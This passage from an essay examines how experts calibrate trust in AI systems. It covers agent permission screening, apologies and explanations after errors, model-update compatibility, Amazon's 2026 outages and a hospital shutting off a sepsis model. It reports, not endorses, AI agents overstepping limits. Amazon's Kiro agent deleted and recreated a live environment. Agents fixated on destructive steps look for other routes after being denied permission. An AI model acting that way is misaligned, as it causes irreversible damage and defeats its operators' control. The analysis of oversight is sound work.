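Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, which make its agent more convenient and let it work longer. It reports that business customers who use automatic screening produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway. It also designed the safety comparison and published it to support a product decision. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason, but an independent test with engineers working on their own systems would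 be more convincing.

Other companies are adopting similar screening. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes its use in the coding tool Cursor, where it is now the default for new users. The screening blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures show that it is convenient, but they don't measure how much harm it prevents.

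Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. People performed badly in the test, but the screening's mistakes suggest a reason to rely on them here. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant, and she is more likely to read an approval request carefully if she sees two in a day than two hundred.

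### Permission by consequence or by trust

An agent's permissions can depend on how much its user trusts it in general, or on what would happen if a particular action went wrong. Currently, they seem to depend heavily on the user. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%.

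Developers may still consider consequences, because a single activity can include both harmless and dangerous actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only permission, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full control of the machine. People apparently distinguish between actions when asked to, but they may stop doing so when they are busy and the product offers one setting for the whole session.

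A user's general trust in an agent is a poor basis for letting it take irreversible actions without asking, because she has seen it take so few of them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for software developers appeared irreversible. At that rate, a user who has watched 1,000 actions has seen about eight irreversible ones. An agent that gets one in ten of those wrong would still have a 43% chance of getting all eight right. Her trust would rest almost entirely on the other 992 actions, which are weak evidence of how the agent handles irreversible ones.

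The same figure suggests that asking only about irreversible actions would produce about eight prompts per 1,000 actions, few enough for users to read properly. Salerno and colleagues recommend that each prompt show whether the user can reverse the action and how. Wu and colleagues propose letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and banning some. Neither team tested whether its proposal leads to better decisions.

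Sorting actions by whether they can be undone is hard. Reading a password file changes nothing, but once the agent has sent the password to someone else, nobody can take it back. A series of harmless steps can also add up to something harmful, so *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes prompts that link each request to the agent's earlier actions. Some reversible mistakes are still expensive, such as taking a shop's website offline for an afternoon.

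Sorting actions by how easily they can be reversed, even imperfectly, seems better than using a single setting based on trust. When a mistake is easy to reverse, the user's trust is a reasonable guide, since being wrong only wastes some of her time. The agent should ask before doing anything that is hard to reverse, however well it has performed so far. Sorting also lets the expert respond to an error more precisely than by withdrawing all of the agent's permissions. For example, a transport planner whose agent sends drivers the wrong rota could let it keep drafting rotas but require her approval before it sends one.

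## What explanations, apologies and updates do to the relationship

After a visible error, the supplier of an AI system can send users a message about it or update the system. In experiments, an acknowledgement and an apology often raised people's trust, but the researchers mostly measured ratings and did not check whether people then made better decisions. An update can make the advice more accurate but the expert's results worse, because she has learned where the old version fails but not where the new one does. Logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for years came to trust it despite its faults, but frequent attempts to improve it disrupted that trust.

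### What a message can tell an expert

Trust repair means saying or changing something after an error to restore justified trust. If a hospital system gives a reassuring score to a patient who then deteriorates, the supplier could send the nurses several kinds of message.

| Content | Example | What a nurse can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Acknowledgement** | "Last night's score for bed 12 was wrong" | Reassess that patient |
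| **Apology** | "We are sorry for the error" | Nothing |
| **Cause** | "The latest blood results did not reach the system" | Look for other patients with missing results |
| **Limit** | "Scores are unreliable for patients on dialysis" | Judge those patients herself |
| **Promise** | "The next version will fix this" | Nothing until the new version arrives |

An apology and a warning about the system's limits can have very different effects on a nurse's decisions. Suppose the system scores 100 patients, 10 of them on dialysis, and it is wrong about 6 of the dialysis patients and 6 of the others. If an apology persuades the nurse to accept every score, she will be right about 88 patients. If a warning that the system is unreliable for dialysis patients leads her to judge those 10 herself, and she gets 9 right, she will be right about 93. She might well report less trust in the system after the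 warning, in which case a hospital that measured only trust would prefer the apology.

People can also lose trust in a system that has made no error. In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox distinguishes errors from unexpected, unexplained behavior and from priorities that differ from the user's. An explanation may be enough for a transport planner who cannot see why a route has changed. But if the system always picks the cheapest route and she wants the one that gets drivers home on time, explaining the choice only confirms that its priorities differ from hers.

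### Explaining a loss to investors

In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) tested explanations on lay investors in South Korea. The participants were online panel members aged 20 to 50 with some experience of investing in funds. All their decisions in the experiments were hypothetical.

The first experiment measured trust before any error. Its 189 participants read identical recommendations, which some believed came from certified financial experts and others from an AI adviser. Average trust was 4.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.44 for the experts. Like most of Logg's lay participants, they initially favored the algorithm.

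In the second experiment, 294 people received three rounds of advice, again from either a human or an AI adviser. Everyone got good advice in round 1. In round 2, about two-thirds got bad advice and then saw that the recommended fund had lost money. Half of that group read an explanation before round 3. It attributed the loss to a decline in biotech, global interest rates and holding too much in one place, and stressed the need to diversify.

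Trust fell sharply after the bad advice. Whether people had seen an error accounted for about 14% of the variation in how their trust changed over the rounds, after removing the effects of other factors (partial eta squared = 0.141). The figure for their stated intention to keep using the adviser was about 12%. The explanation accounted for less, at 8.6% for trust and 2.3% for intended use.

| Average trust (out of 7) | Round 1 | Round 3 |
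|---|---|---|
| Good advice throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

The simplest interpretation of Han and Ko's results is that one more round of good advice restored trust, with or without an explanation. Han and Ko conclude that explanations repair trust, because people who read one recovered more between rounds 2 and 3. That is hard to accept because the two groups that saw an error started and finished with almost the same average trust, so the explanation group must have recovered more because it had fallen further in round 2. According to the description of the procedure, participants gave their round 2 ratings before the explanation appeared, so it cannot have caused that deeper fall.

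Trust recovered more than it would have if people had simply counted successes and failures, since one success after a failure leaves the count below where it began. But trust also rose in the group that never saw an error, so part of the recovery may just come from people growing more comfortable with the task.

The fall in trust did not differ detectably between people who thought their adviser was human and people who thought it was an AI, although the paper presents trust in AI as unusually sensitive to errors.

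The most relevant result for expert users concerns financial literacy, which Han and Ko measured with six questions. People who scored higher lost more trust after the error and regained more afterwards. This fits the idea that knowledgeable users respond more to evidence, but the effect was small (it explained about 1.5% of the variation in trust), and a high score on a short quiz does not show that someone has a financial adviser's expertise.

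An expert would also want to know why the adviser recommended the fund and which later recommendations might be wrong for the same reason. The explanation these participants got, that biotech shares had fallen, covers only why the fund lost money. Han and Ko compared giving an explanation with giving none, so their experiment cannot show whether an explanation that named a fault in the adviser's method would have worked better.

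### Robots that admit a mistake

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied repeated robot errors. Fifty-four people, mostly students and university staff with no experience of working with robots, each solved six tangram puzzles with a robot arm, taking turns with it to place pieces. The researchers made the robot fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as though it were holding one.

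Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw three different kinds of failure. Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after an error-free first puzzle, dropped to 5.69 after the first failure, and changed little after that. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, though people who saw different failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second one.

The robot's response to each failure mattered more. It either continued in silence, played a recorded apology that mentioned a possible error and asked the participant to make any necessary fixes, or played an apology that named the failure, after which it corrected a misplaced or dropped piece. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people trusted the robot more when it played either apology than when it continued in silence. Trust did not clearly differ between the vague apology and the specific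 one with a repair. After a freeze, none of the responses made a significant difference, perhaps because the robot had already resumed work and nothing was left to fix.

A vague admission apparently accounted for most of the gain in trust. This makes trust ratings a poor way to choose between messages, because the specific message is far more useful to someone who has to find the problem. A larger study might detect a benefit from the repair. The experimenters had also told participants in advance that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes, which may have made its silence look worse.

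The researchers scripted both the failures and the messages, so the robot never had to detect a failure. A real system can report only the errors that it or somebody else has detected. The Allegheny tool could not have apologised for a wrong score, because it calculated the score correctly from inputs that were zeros.

Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. But they also cite Nesset and colleagues, who found that when a robot failed again after a promise, trust fell further than if the robot had not responded to the first failure. A supplier takes the same risk when it announces a fix before testing it properly.

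### More trust in a system that is still wrong

A message can raise trust without improving the system. *CRiDiT* (2026) compares people's trust in a system with a running measure of how trustworthy the system actually is. Its participants included hiring experts and people with no expertise in finance. On four occasions, someone who already trusted the system too much received an explanation meant to complement its output. Trust rose on three of these, and the gap between trust and trustworthiness narrowed on only one. On six other occasions when people had trusted the system too much, the researchers corrected the system itself, and the gap narrowed every time.

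These numbers are far too small to give reliable rates, but the mechanism is clear enough. An explanation changes only the user's opinion, so a reassuring one makes matters worse if she is already overconfident.

The same study recorded 25 occasions when the system deteriorated. In 16 of them, people's trust did not change, among experts as well as non-experts. Corrections sometimes reduced trust, probably because they revealed a flaw that the person had not noticed. A supplier that wants high trust scores therefore has a reason to fix faults quietly, even though experts who have already acted on faulty output need to know about the faults.

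*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes how professionals responded to a prototype that advises on nurses' shifts. Several participants said they trusted the advice more when it came with an explanation. Some worried about acting on wrong advice, and one of them pointed out that relying on it blindly could let planning errors affect patients. Another said, "I'm not skeptical at all. I trust the system." That last answer is the most worrying for safety, even if it raises the average trust rating.

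A client may be watching when an AI corrects an expert. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student whose adviser was helping to plan a course schedule. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI assistant caught the mistake before the schedule was final. People who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return, even though every schedule ended up correct. The AI's correction did not raise their trust in the AI, and its involvement did not significantly change how much the adviser lost.

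The participants were judging someone else's expertise and could not check the schedule, so the study does not show how advisers feel about the AI. It does suggest why a professional might dislike a system that corrects her in front of a client, since she loses standing and nobody else gains any. Letting her see the correction first would avoid this, but the client might reasonably want to know about a mistake that affected them.

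### When a better model gives worse results

Users also have to cope with changes to the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She does not know this, so she keeps relying on it for them.

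Their measure of this problem is the compatibility of the new version with the old one:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 90, but the new one gets 8 of the original 80 wrong. Compatibility is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.90. Eight of the new version's ten errors are in cases where the expert had learned to expect none and has stopped checking.

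How much this hurts depends on how well she knew the old version. Suppose she knew it perfectly, so she accepted its answer in the 80 cases it got right and worked out the other 20 herself, getting 18 right.

| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, new habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the system gets right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Cases the expert works out herself | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Correct results | 98 | 90 | 99 |

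The system now gets ten more cases right, but she ends up with eight fewer correct answers. She also still does 20 cases by hand, although the new version gets 18 of those right. Once she has learned where it fails, she can work out only the 10 cases it gets wrong, get 9 of them right and finish with one more correct answer than before the update. If she keeps her old habits for 100 cases and then adapts completely, she will need another 800 cases to make up for the eight answers she lost, though she will save time as soon as she adapts.

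The update hurts the person who had learned the system's weaknesses, while a colleague who had always accepted every answer would immediately go from 80 correct results to 90.

Overall accuracy limits the number of new errors, because a version with ten errors cannot have more than ten new ones. In this example, compatibility could not fall below 0.875. But the two accuracy figures, usually the only ones a supplier publishes, don't show whether the expert will meet ten new errors or none. An employer with a file of past cases and known outcomes could run both versions on it and calculate compatibility in an afternoon.

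### Testing updates on crowd workers

Bansal and colleagues used a game to test the effect of an update. Lay crowd workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and break even. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting everything would have earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to work out when Marvin was wrong, for example whenever the object was a blue square.

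After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for some players. One group got a compatible update, after which Marvin made errors only on some of the objects it had got wrong before, for instance only on small blue squares. Another group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. Players did better after the compatible update, but after the incompatible one they did worse than players whose version had never changed.

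The payments help explain why. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. At an extra 0.2 cents per object, a player would need 80 objects to recover the 16 cents lost to one unexpected error, and only 75 remained. The researchers chose the heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work. With milder penalties, an incompatible update would do less damage and might still be worthwhile.

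Nobody could be an expert in this game, because the researchers assigned the right answers at random. A nurse can also spot a new error in other ways, such as by looking at the patient. But she has other work besides studying the system's mistakes, and she often learns of them late or not at all, whereas the players got feedback after every object. It is hard to say whether working experts would relearn a system faster or more slowly than the players did.

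### The price of compatibility

Retraining a model on more data can make it wrong on cases that the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of model to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Performance improved in all six comparisons, but compatibility, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than most updates, so these figures probably overstate the usual disruption.

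The researchers then changed how the new model learns. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, L, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. They added a term they call dissonance, D, which counts the loss again for cases that the old model got right:

new loss = L + λ × D

The developer sets λ, and at zero the old model has no influence. As λ rises, training penalizes errors the old model did not make more heavily than errors it did, which makes the new model more compatible but eventually less accurate. On the three prediction tasks, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility required a large loss.

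An error matters to a user only if she would have relied on the system in that case. If a doctor always judges patients on dialysis herself, new errors on those patients don't affect her. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) applies this idea by fitting the trade-off to individual users. That could suit someone who works alone, but on a hospital ward two nurses could see different scores for the same patient, and one nurse's warning about how the system behaves might be wrong for the other.

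### Planners who had used a system for years

Most of this evidence comes from lay people in sessions of less than an hour. Kahr and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, instead interviewed logistics experts, including truck drivers, who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. DB Schenker, a logistics company, supported the research.

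The experts readily pointed out the system's imperfections, yet their trust in it had grown. In their review of earlier work, Tabatabaei and colleagues attribute this to predictability, as users had learned to anticipate the system's suggestions and adjust them slightly where necessary. If a planner expects an error, she can fix it in a few minutes, so she can find a system with known faults easier to work with than a better but less predictable one.

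This would explain why inconsistencies and frequent efforts to improve the system disrupted trust. According to Kahr and colleagues, both made the system harder for the experts to control and understand. The compatibility measure captures the same problem from the developer's side. If each update changes where some of the errors occur, and the next update arrives before the planner has found them, her knowledge of the system's errors is always out of date.

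The interviews support that account but don't prove it. They record what people remembered and felt, and nobody measured the compatibility of the updates or the quality of the plans before and after. People who could not tolerate the system may also have left, which would make trust seem to grow.

Growing trust can also cause problems. Kahr's thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, combines the interviews with laboratory studies, including one in which people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks. It concludes that familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, sometimes too tolerant, and that trust and reliance developed differently. Early experiences could also set people's habits, so they kept relying on a system too much or too little after its performance had changed.

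The experts sometimes overrode the system for reasons that had nothing to do with trust, rejecting plans they knew were correct in order to protect their colleagues' well-being. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, found something similar at a Central European bakery chain, where they analysed almost a million forecasting decisions and interviewed staff. The bakers overruled the system's forecasts partly because they could see and sense things it had no data on, and partly for reasons of craft that had little to do with economic efficiency.

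A manager who takes every override as a sign of distrust might respond to these people with explanations, training or a more accurate model. None of those would change the mind of a planner who already knows the plan is correct.

### Introducing a new version

Suppliers and employers have several ways to make an update less disruptive.

| Option | What it gives the expert | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
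| **Retraining that penalises new errors** | Fewer surprises | Tested on three prediction tasks, and compatible updates helped crowd workers |
| **Release notes that name changed behavior** | A list of what to check again | Proposed only |
| **Staged update** | Warnings from colleagues who get it first | Proposed only |
| **Parallel running** | Direct comparison of the two versions | Proposed only |
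| **Record of corrected faults** | Knowledge of which workarounds she can drop | Proposed only |

None of these studies tested the four proposals with experts. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a less compatible update may be acceptable if the developer can explain to users how the model has changed, which is roughly what good release notes would do. The doctor in their example needed to learn from such notes that the new version makes more mistakes on elderly patients. A promise of "improved accuracy" would not have helped her. To write useful notes, the supplier has to compare the two versions on different groups of patients and be willing to publish an unflattering result.

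Parallel running looks the most promising for an employer that does not want to depend on the supplier. For a few weeks, the old version keeps giving advice while the new one runs beside it, and someone examines the cases where their answers differ. In the example with 80 and 90 right answers, assuming yes-or-no decisions, the answers would differ in 26 of 100 cases, with the new version right in 18 and wrong in 8. A reviewer could therefore find all of the new errors by looking at about a quarter of the cases. The review would miss the two errors that both versions share, but the expert already knows to check those.

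The method is less likely to catch rare errors. If the new version introduces a mistake in one case in 500, the employer would have to run both versions on about 1,500 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a small clinic might need years to see that many cases.

A staged update limits the risk by giving the new version to a few experts first. If the employer chooses them at random, it can compare their results with everyone else's to find out whether the update helps in practice. During the rollout, however, colleagues are working with different versions, so the tips they swap about the system's weaknesses may be wrong for the other version.

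A record of corrected faults would help with the opposite problem, where an expert keeps checking for an error that no longer occurs. It should list what each correction does not cover, such as the Codex histories that were already stuck. It should also list any fault that comes back, since people who believed it was gone will have stopped checking for it.

The logistics experts' experience suggests that employers should also consider how often they update. Suppliers could combine small improvements into a few scheduled releases, so that experts have time to learn each version. Waiting leaves known errors in place, so this would be a poor way to handle a fault that endangers patients, but a gain of half a percentage point in average accuracy can probably wait.

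## How organisations change the rules after a failure

A nurse can learn which patients an AI system misjudges, and a developer can keep her own agent away from a database. But their employers decide who must approve a change, which systems a tool may access, whether the tool stays on, and who takes the blame when it fails. Employers can easily choose a rule that does not fit what went wrong.

After outages on its retail website in March 2026, Amazon reportedly made its most important systems harder to change but kept its AI tools running. The outage that reportedly lost the most orders came from a change that had not gone through formal approval, so requiring another signature on AI-assisted work would probably not have prevented it. By contrast, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert model in 2020.

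### Three accounts of the Amazon outages

Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents in one week. In one, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Managers discussed the outages on 10 March at a weekly operations meeting.

The Financial Times reported an email about that meeting from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the email announced that more senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level colleagues. A briefing document also linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other factors. The newspaper saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to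 AI before the meeting.

Business Insider, also citing internal documents, described a different rule. According to NDTV's summary, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Two people had to review each change, and the engineer had to record it in an internal approval tool. Automated checks applied the company's reliability rules. Treadwell called these measures temporary and said they would add "controlled friction" while Amazon built more durable safeguards.

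Amazon disputes the Financial Times account. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI, through the advice drawn from an outdated wiki, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It also notes that the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims.

Business Insider's report and Amazon's denial can both be true, because a rule that covers every change to a critical system, whichever tool the engineer used, is not specific to AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and the company's denial of the senior sign-off. The sign-off is harder to reconcile with Amazon's statement. Treadwell may have announced a plan that never took effect, or the company may be defining "approval requirement" narrowly.

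Outsiders cannot check the internal documents, and Amazon has a commercial reason to play down the role of AI because it sells AI coding tools. The existence of the sign-off rule is therefore unproven. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* both treat it as fact, so any lessons they draw from it are uncertain.

### What each rule would have caught

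Business Insider's report gives causes and losses for two of the outages.

| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported loss** | 120,000 orders | 6.3 million orders |
| **Reported cause** | Partly Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q | A change made without the formal documentation and approval process |
| **Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes** | Might have helped | Probably irrelevant |
| **Two reviewers on critical systems** | Might have helped | Would have helped only if engineers could not skip it |

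By these figures, the outage linked to AI accounted for about 2% of the orders lost on the two days. That outage may be the incident involving the outdated wiki, but neither Amazon nor the press reports confirm this.

Even in that case, a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes could have missed the problem. The engineer took advice from an AI tool, and Amazon maintains that no AI-written code was involved. An engineer who reads an AI's answer and then types the change herself may not think of it as AI-assisted, and the code would not show where the idea came from. A rule based on which system the change affects avoids this difficulty.

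The outage of 5 March raises a different problem. If an engineer can release a change without the existing approval, adding a second reviewer slows the approval process and makes bypassing it more tempting. Software that blocks any change without a recorded approval would prevent engineers from bypassing the process. The automated checks in the reset may have done this, but the reports do not describe them in enough detail to tell.

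### After the 90 days

The reset should have ended around June 2026. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether it dropped the rules, extended them or made them permanent, and it has published no figures on outages before and after.

In June, Eric Brandwine, an engineer and vice president at Amazon Security, argued publicly against relying on repeated human approval of an agent's actions. He said that people start well but are soon doing a poor job, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He preferred limits enforced by software and a clear record of who deployed each agent. These measures resemble the durable safeguards that Treadwell had promised, but Brandwine was not describing the retail reset.

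By October, Amazon was urging engineers to use more AI. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) told them that AI would be at the center of software engineering and they should apply it to their daily work as soon as possible. Amazon did not give up the tools after the outages, whatever happened to the reset.

Even if Amazon released its outage figures, a before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of the new rules. Suppose severe incidents happen at random and average one a week. A week with four or more would then occur about once a year, and the following week would average one even if nobody had changed the rules. Treadwell's reference to a trend since the third quarter of 2025 suggests that the outages were more than bad luck, but some improvement was likely even without new rules.

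With 335 systems, the company could have run a much better test by applying the rules to a random half straight away and to the rest six weeks later. Severe outages are rare, so it would also have had to count smaller faults, such as changes that engineers had to reverse within a day.

### A hospital that switched its system off

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Michigan hospital deactivated its sepsis model in April 2020. The model came from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records. The Covid-19 pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and what their symptoms meant. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had fevers because of the virus, and the model raised alerts for people who did not have sepsis.

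The model was still working as designed, but the patients no longer resembled those in its training data. Finlayson and colleagues call this dataset shift.

Other hospitals had the same increase in alerts. *Quantifying Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the Epic model's daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. If 12 of every 100 alerts had been right before the pandemic, and each took ten minutes to investigate, staff would have spent 83 minutes for each true case. If the number of true cases then stayed the same while alerts rose by 43%, staff who already had little time to spare would have spent 119 minutes for each one.

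A nurse could dismiss each alert but could not stop more from appearing. The committee that governed the hospital's clinical AI took the model out of use. It did not need to prove that every alert was wrong or wait for Epic to repair the model.

Suspending the system also removes its correct alerts, so the decision depends on how much the system was contributing. Switching off a more accurate model could have led to deaths, but this one was probably contributing little. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on Michigan's own patients from before the pandemic and found that it would have raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The study came out more than a year after the shutdown, so the committee may not have known this.

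Finlayson and colleagues do not report whether the hospital later restored the model or replaced it. In 2022 Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the health news outlet STAT. Local training would have made the model fit Michigan's usual patients better but would not have prepared it for a new disease.

When a hospital suspends a model, it should also set the conditions for using it again. For example, it could keep the model running with its alerts hidden, then show them again once a review of recent cases found that enough of the alerts were correct. Without set conditions, the model may stay off out of habit, or return because the person who objected to it has left.

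### Matching the rule to the cause

Each of these changes deals with a different kind of failure and takes a different amount of experts' time.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Load on senior experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra review** | Mistakes that another person can recognise before release | Continuous, and grows with the number of changes |
| **Narrower permissions** | Harmful actions by an agent, or by someone with too much access | Setting the limits, then dealing with requests for exceptions |
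| **Corrected source data** | Wrong advice based on outdated or missing information | Heavy at first, then occasional |
| **Suspension** | A system that no longer suits the cases it receives | All of the system's useful work returns to people, but its false alarms stop |

The load from extra review depends greatly on who may do it. Suppose a team of ten engineers, two of them senior, makes 60 changes a week, 36 of them AI-assisted changes by junior or mid-level engineers, and each review takes 20 minutes. Senior sign-off on those 36 would take 12 hours a week, or six hours for each senior engineer. If 10 of the 60 changes affect critical systems and each needs two reviewers, those reviews would take less than seven hours in total. Any qualified colleague could do them, so spread across the team they would take 40 minutes each. Some of this time is not new, because Amazon already had ordinary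 code reviews.

The Decoder expects that requiring senior sign-off will shift experienced developers from building software to reviewing what AI has built. That would worsen the loss of practice that Bainbridge described and leave senior developers less time to teach junior engineers.

Narrower permissions would have done little to stop the engineer who followed the wiki's advice, since she was presumably authorised to make the change. They are more relevant to an earlier, separately disputed incident. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services tool for tracking cloud costs went down in one region for 13 hours. According to the Financial Times's sources, as GeekWire reports, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a faulty set of access rights), not the AI. On either account, tighter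 access could have prevented the deletion. Amazon responded by adding safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Permissions are not fully reliable either. Brandwine described agents that fixate on one destructive step, such as deleting a database to upgrade it, and look for another way to do it when told they lack permission. Amazon therefore bans certain destructive actions, sets a maximum on each agent's rights, and generates narrower rights for each task. He said that explaining to the agent why an action was forbidden gave "dramatically better results", but The Next Web gives no figures.

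When an AI gives bad advice based on an outdated wiki, the most direct fix is to correct the wiki. Amazon reports that it fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance. A correction helps everyone who reads the page, including people who never use the AI. Other outdated pages are hard to find before someone acts on them, and the people who can recognise them are often the senior engineers who would also be doing the reviews.

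Wharton recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources. If the tool had shown the wiki page and the date of its last edit, the engineer would have had a reason to ask a colleague. This proposal is easy to implement but untested, and the date of the last edit is only a rough guide to whether a page is correct.

None of these changes limits the damage from an error that gets through. Amazon blames its systems for letting the wiki mistake spread, which suggests it should release each change to a small share of customers first. If the fault of 5 March had reached only 1% of shoppers for the same length of time, Amazon would have lost roughly 63,000 orders instead of 6.3 million. This approach does not require anyone to recognise a fault in advance, but someone still has to notice it before the release goes further.

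### Whether a second signature finds errors

Critics of human sign-off argue that it gives the company someone to blame without making errors more likely to be found. IBM has called putting humans in the loop "liability laundering", according to The Next Web. The question also matters outside software, since *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the safeguard that US policymakers increasingly turn to when government uses AI.

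Adding a second reviewer helps little if each reviewer becomes less careful because the other is also checking. Suppose one reviewer finds 60% of faulty changes. A second, equally careful reviewer who works independently finds 60% of the rest, so together they find 84%. But if each relaxes and finds only 40%, together they find 64%. The company has then doubled the reviewing time for a gain of four percentage points over one careful reviewer.

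The evidence on approval fatigue makes this worry realistic, but that evidence comes from people answering an agent's prompts in the middle of other work. An engineer who sits down to review a colleague's change to the payment system has more context and more reason to be careful. No one has directly measured what Amazon's reviewers caught.

A reviewer who consults the same outdated wiki will miss the error too. A senior engineer might catch it because she remembers that the system changed last year, but a long-serving engineer from another team might know no more than the author. The best argument for requiring senior reviewers therefore supports choosing reviewers who know that particular system.

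Sign-off could reduce outages even if reviewers never found a fault. An engineer who has to explain her change to two colleagues may check it first, and slower approval means fewer changes each week. Treadwell's phrase "controlled friction" could describe both effects. But if most of the benefit comes from delay, the company could get it without taking reviewers' time, for instance by banning releases to the checkout system during busy hours.

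An employer can test whether reviewers are catching faults or only signing off. It can count how many changes they send back and how many of those contained a real fault. It can also plant a few harmless faults in changes that will never reach customers. If reviewers approve nearly all of those changes, their signatures only show who was responsible.

### Who takes the blame

Amazon attributed both the December disruption and the AI-related retail incident to "user error". Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of the company, mocked its account of the December disruption for blaming only the person who gave the AI its instructions and permissions. The label is partly accurate. In the wiki incident, an engineer followed bad advice that she could have checked. But people also left the wiki out of date, gave the tool access to it, and designed systems in which one team's mistake could spread.

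A company can call a failure user error and still change its controls, as Amazon did after the December event. The label matters more to the people involved, because engineers who expect to be blamed for following an AI's advice have a reason not to mention that they used it. If they leave it out, their employer lacks the information it needs to correct the source of the error.

Brandwine's answer is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the activity log records that an agent did something on behalf of a named person, who remains responsible for it. This makes it easier to reconstruct what happened, and people may think harder before giving an agent wide access. It works less well for advice, because when an engineer acts on an AI's answer herself, a log of actions records only her.

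Responsibility is also fairer when the person who carries it can reduce the risk. A senior engineer who must approve 36 changes a week, and whose manager complains whenever she delays one, is responsible for the results but has little control over them. Holding her responsible is more reasonable if she is allowed to refuse changes, take the time to test them, and send the tool's owners a list of its recurring mistakes.

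In an October memo, Terkowitz asked people whose work does not benefit from current AI tools to document why, tell their colleagues and take it to their manager, according to *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026). Terkowitz also recommended looking at the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools. Neely, an adviser on AI governance, argues that engineers will keep bad news to themselves if low use of the tools can harm their careers. He offers no data on whether this has happened at Amazon.

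The risk exists wherever an employer counts use of a tool as a sign of good work. An engineer who stops using it for one kind of task after a visible error looks the same in the adoption figures as someone who never tried it. Her manager could tell them apart by asking for the cases where the tool failed.
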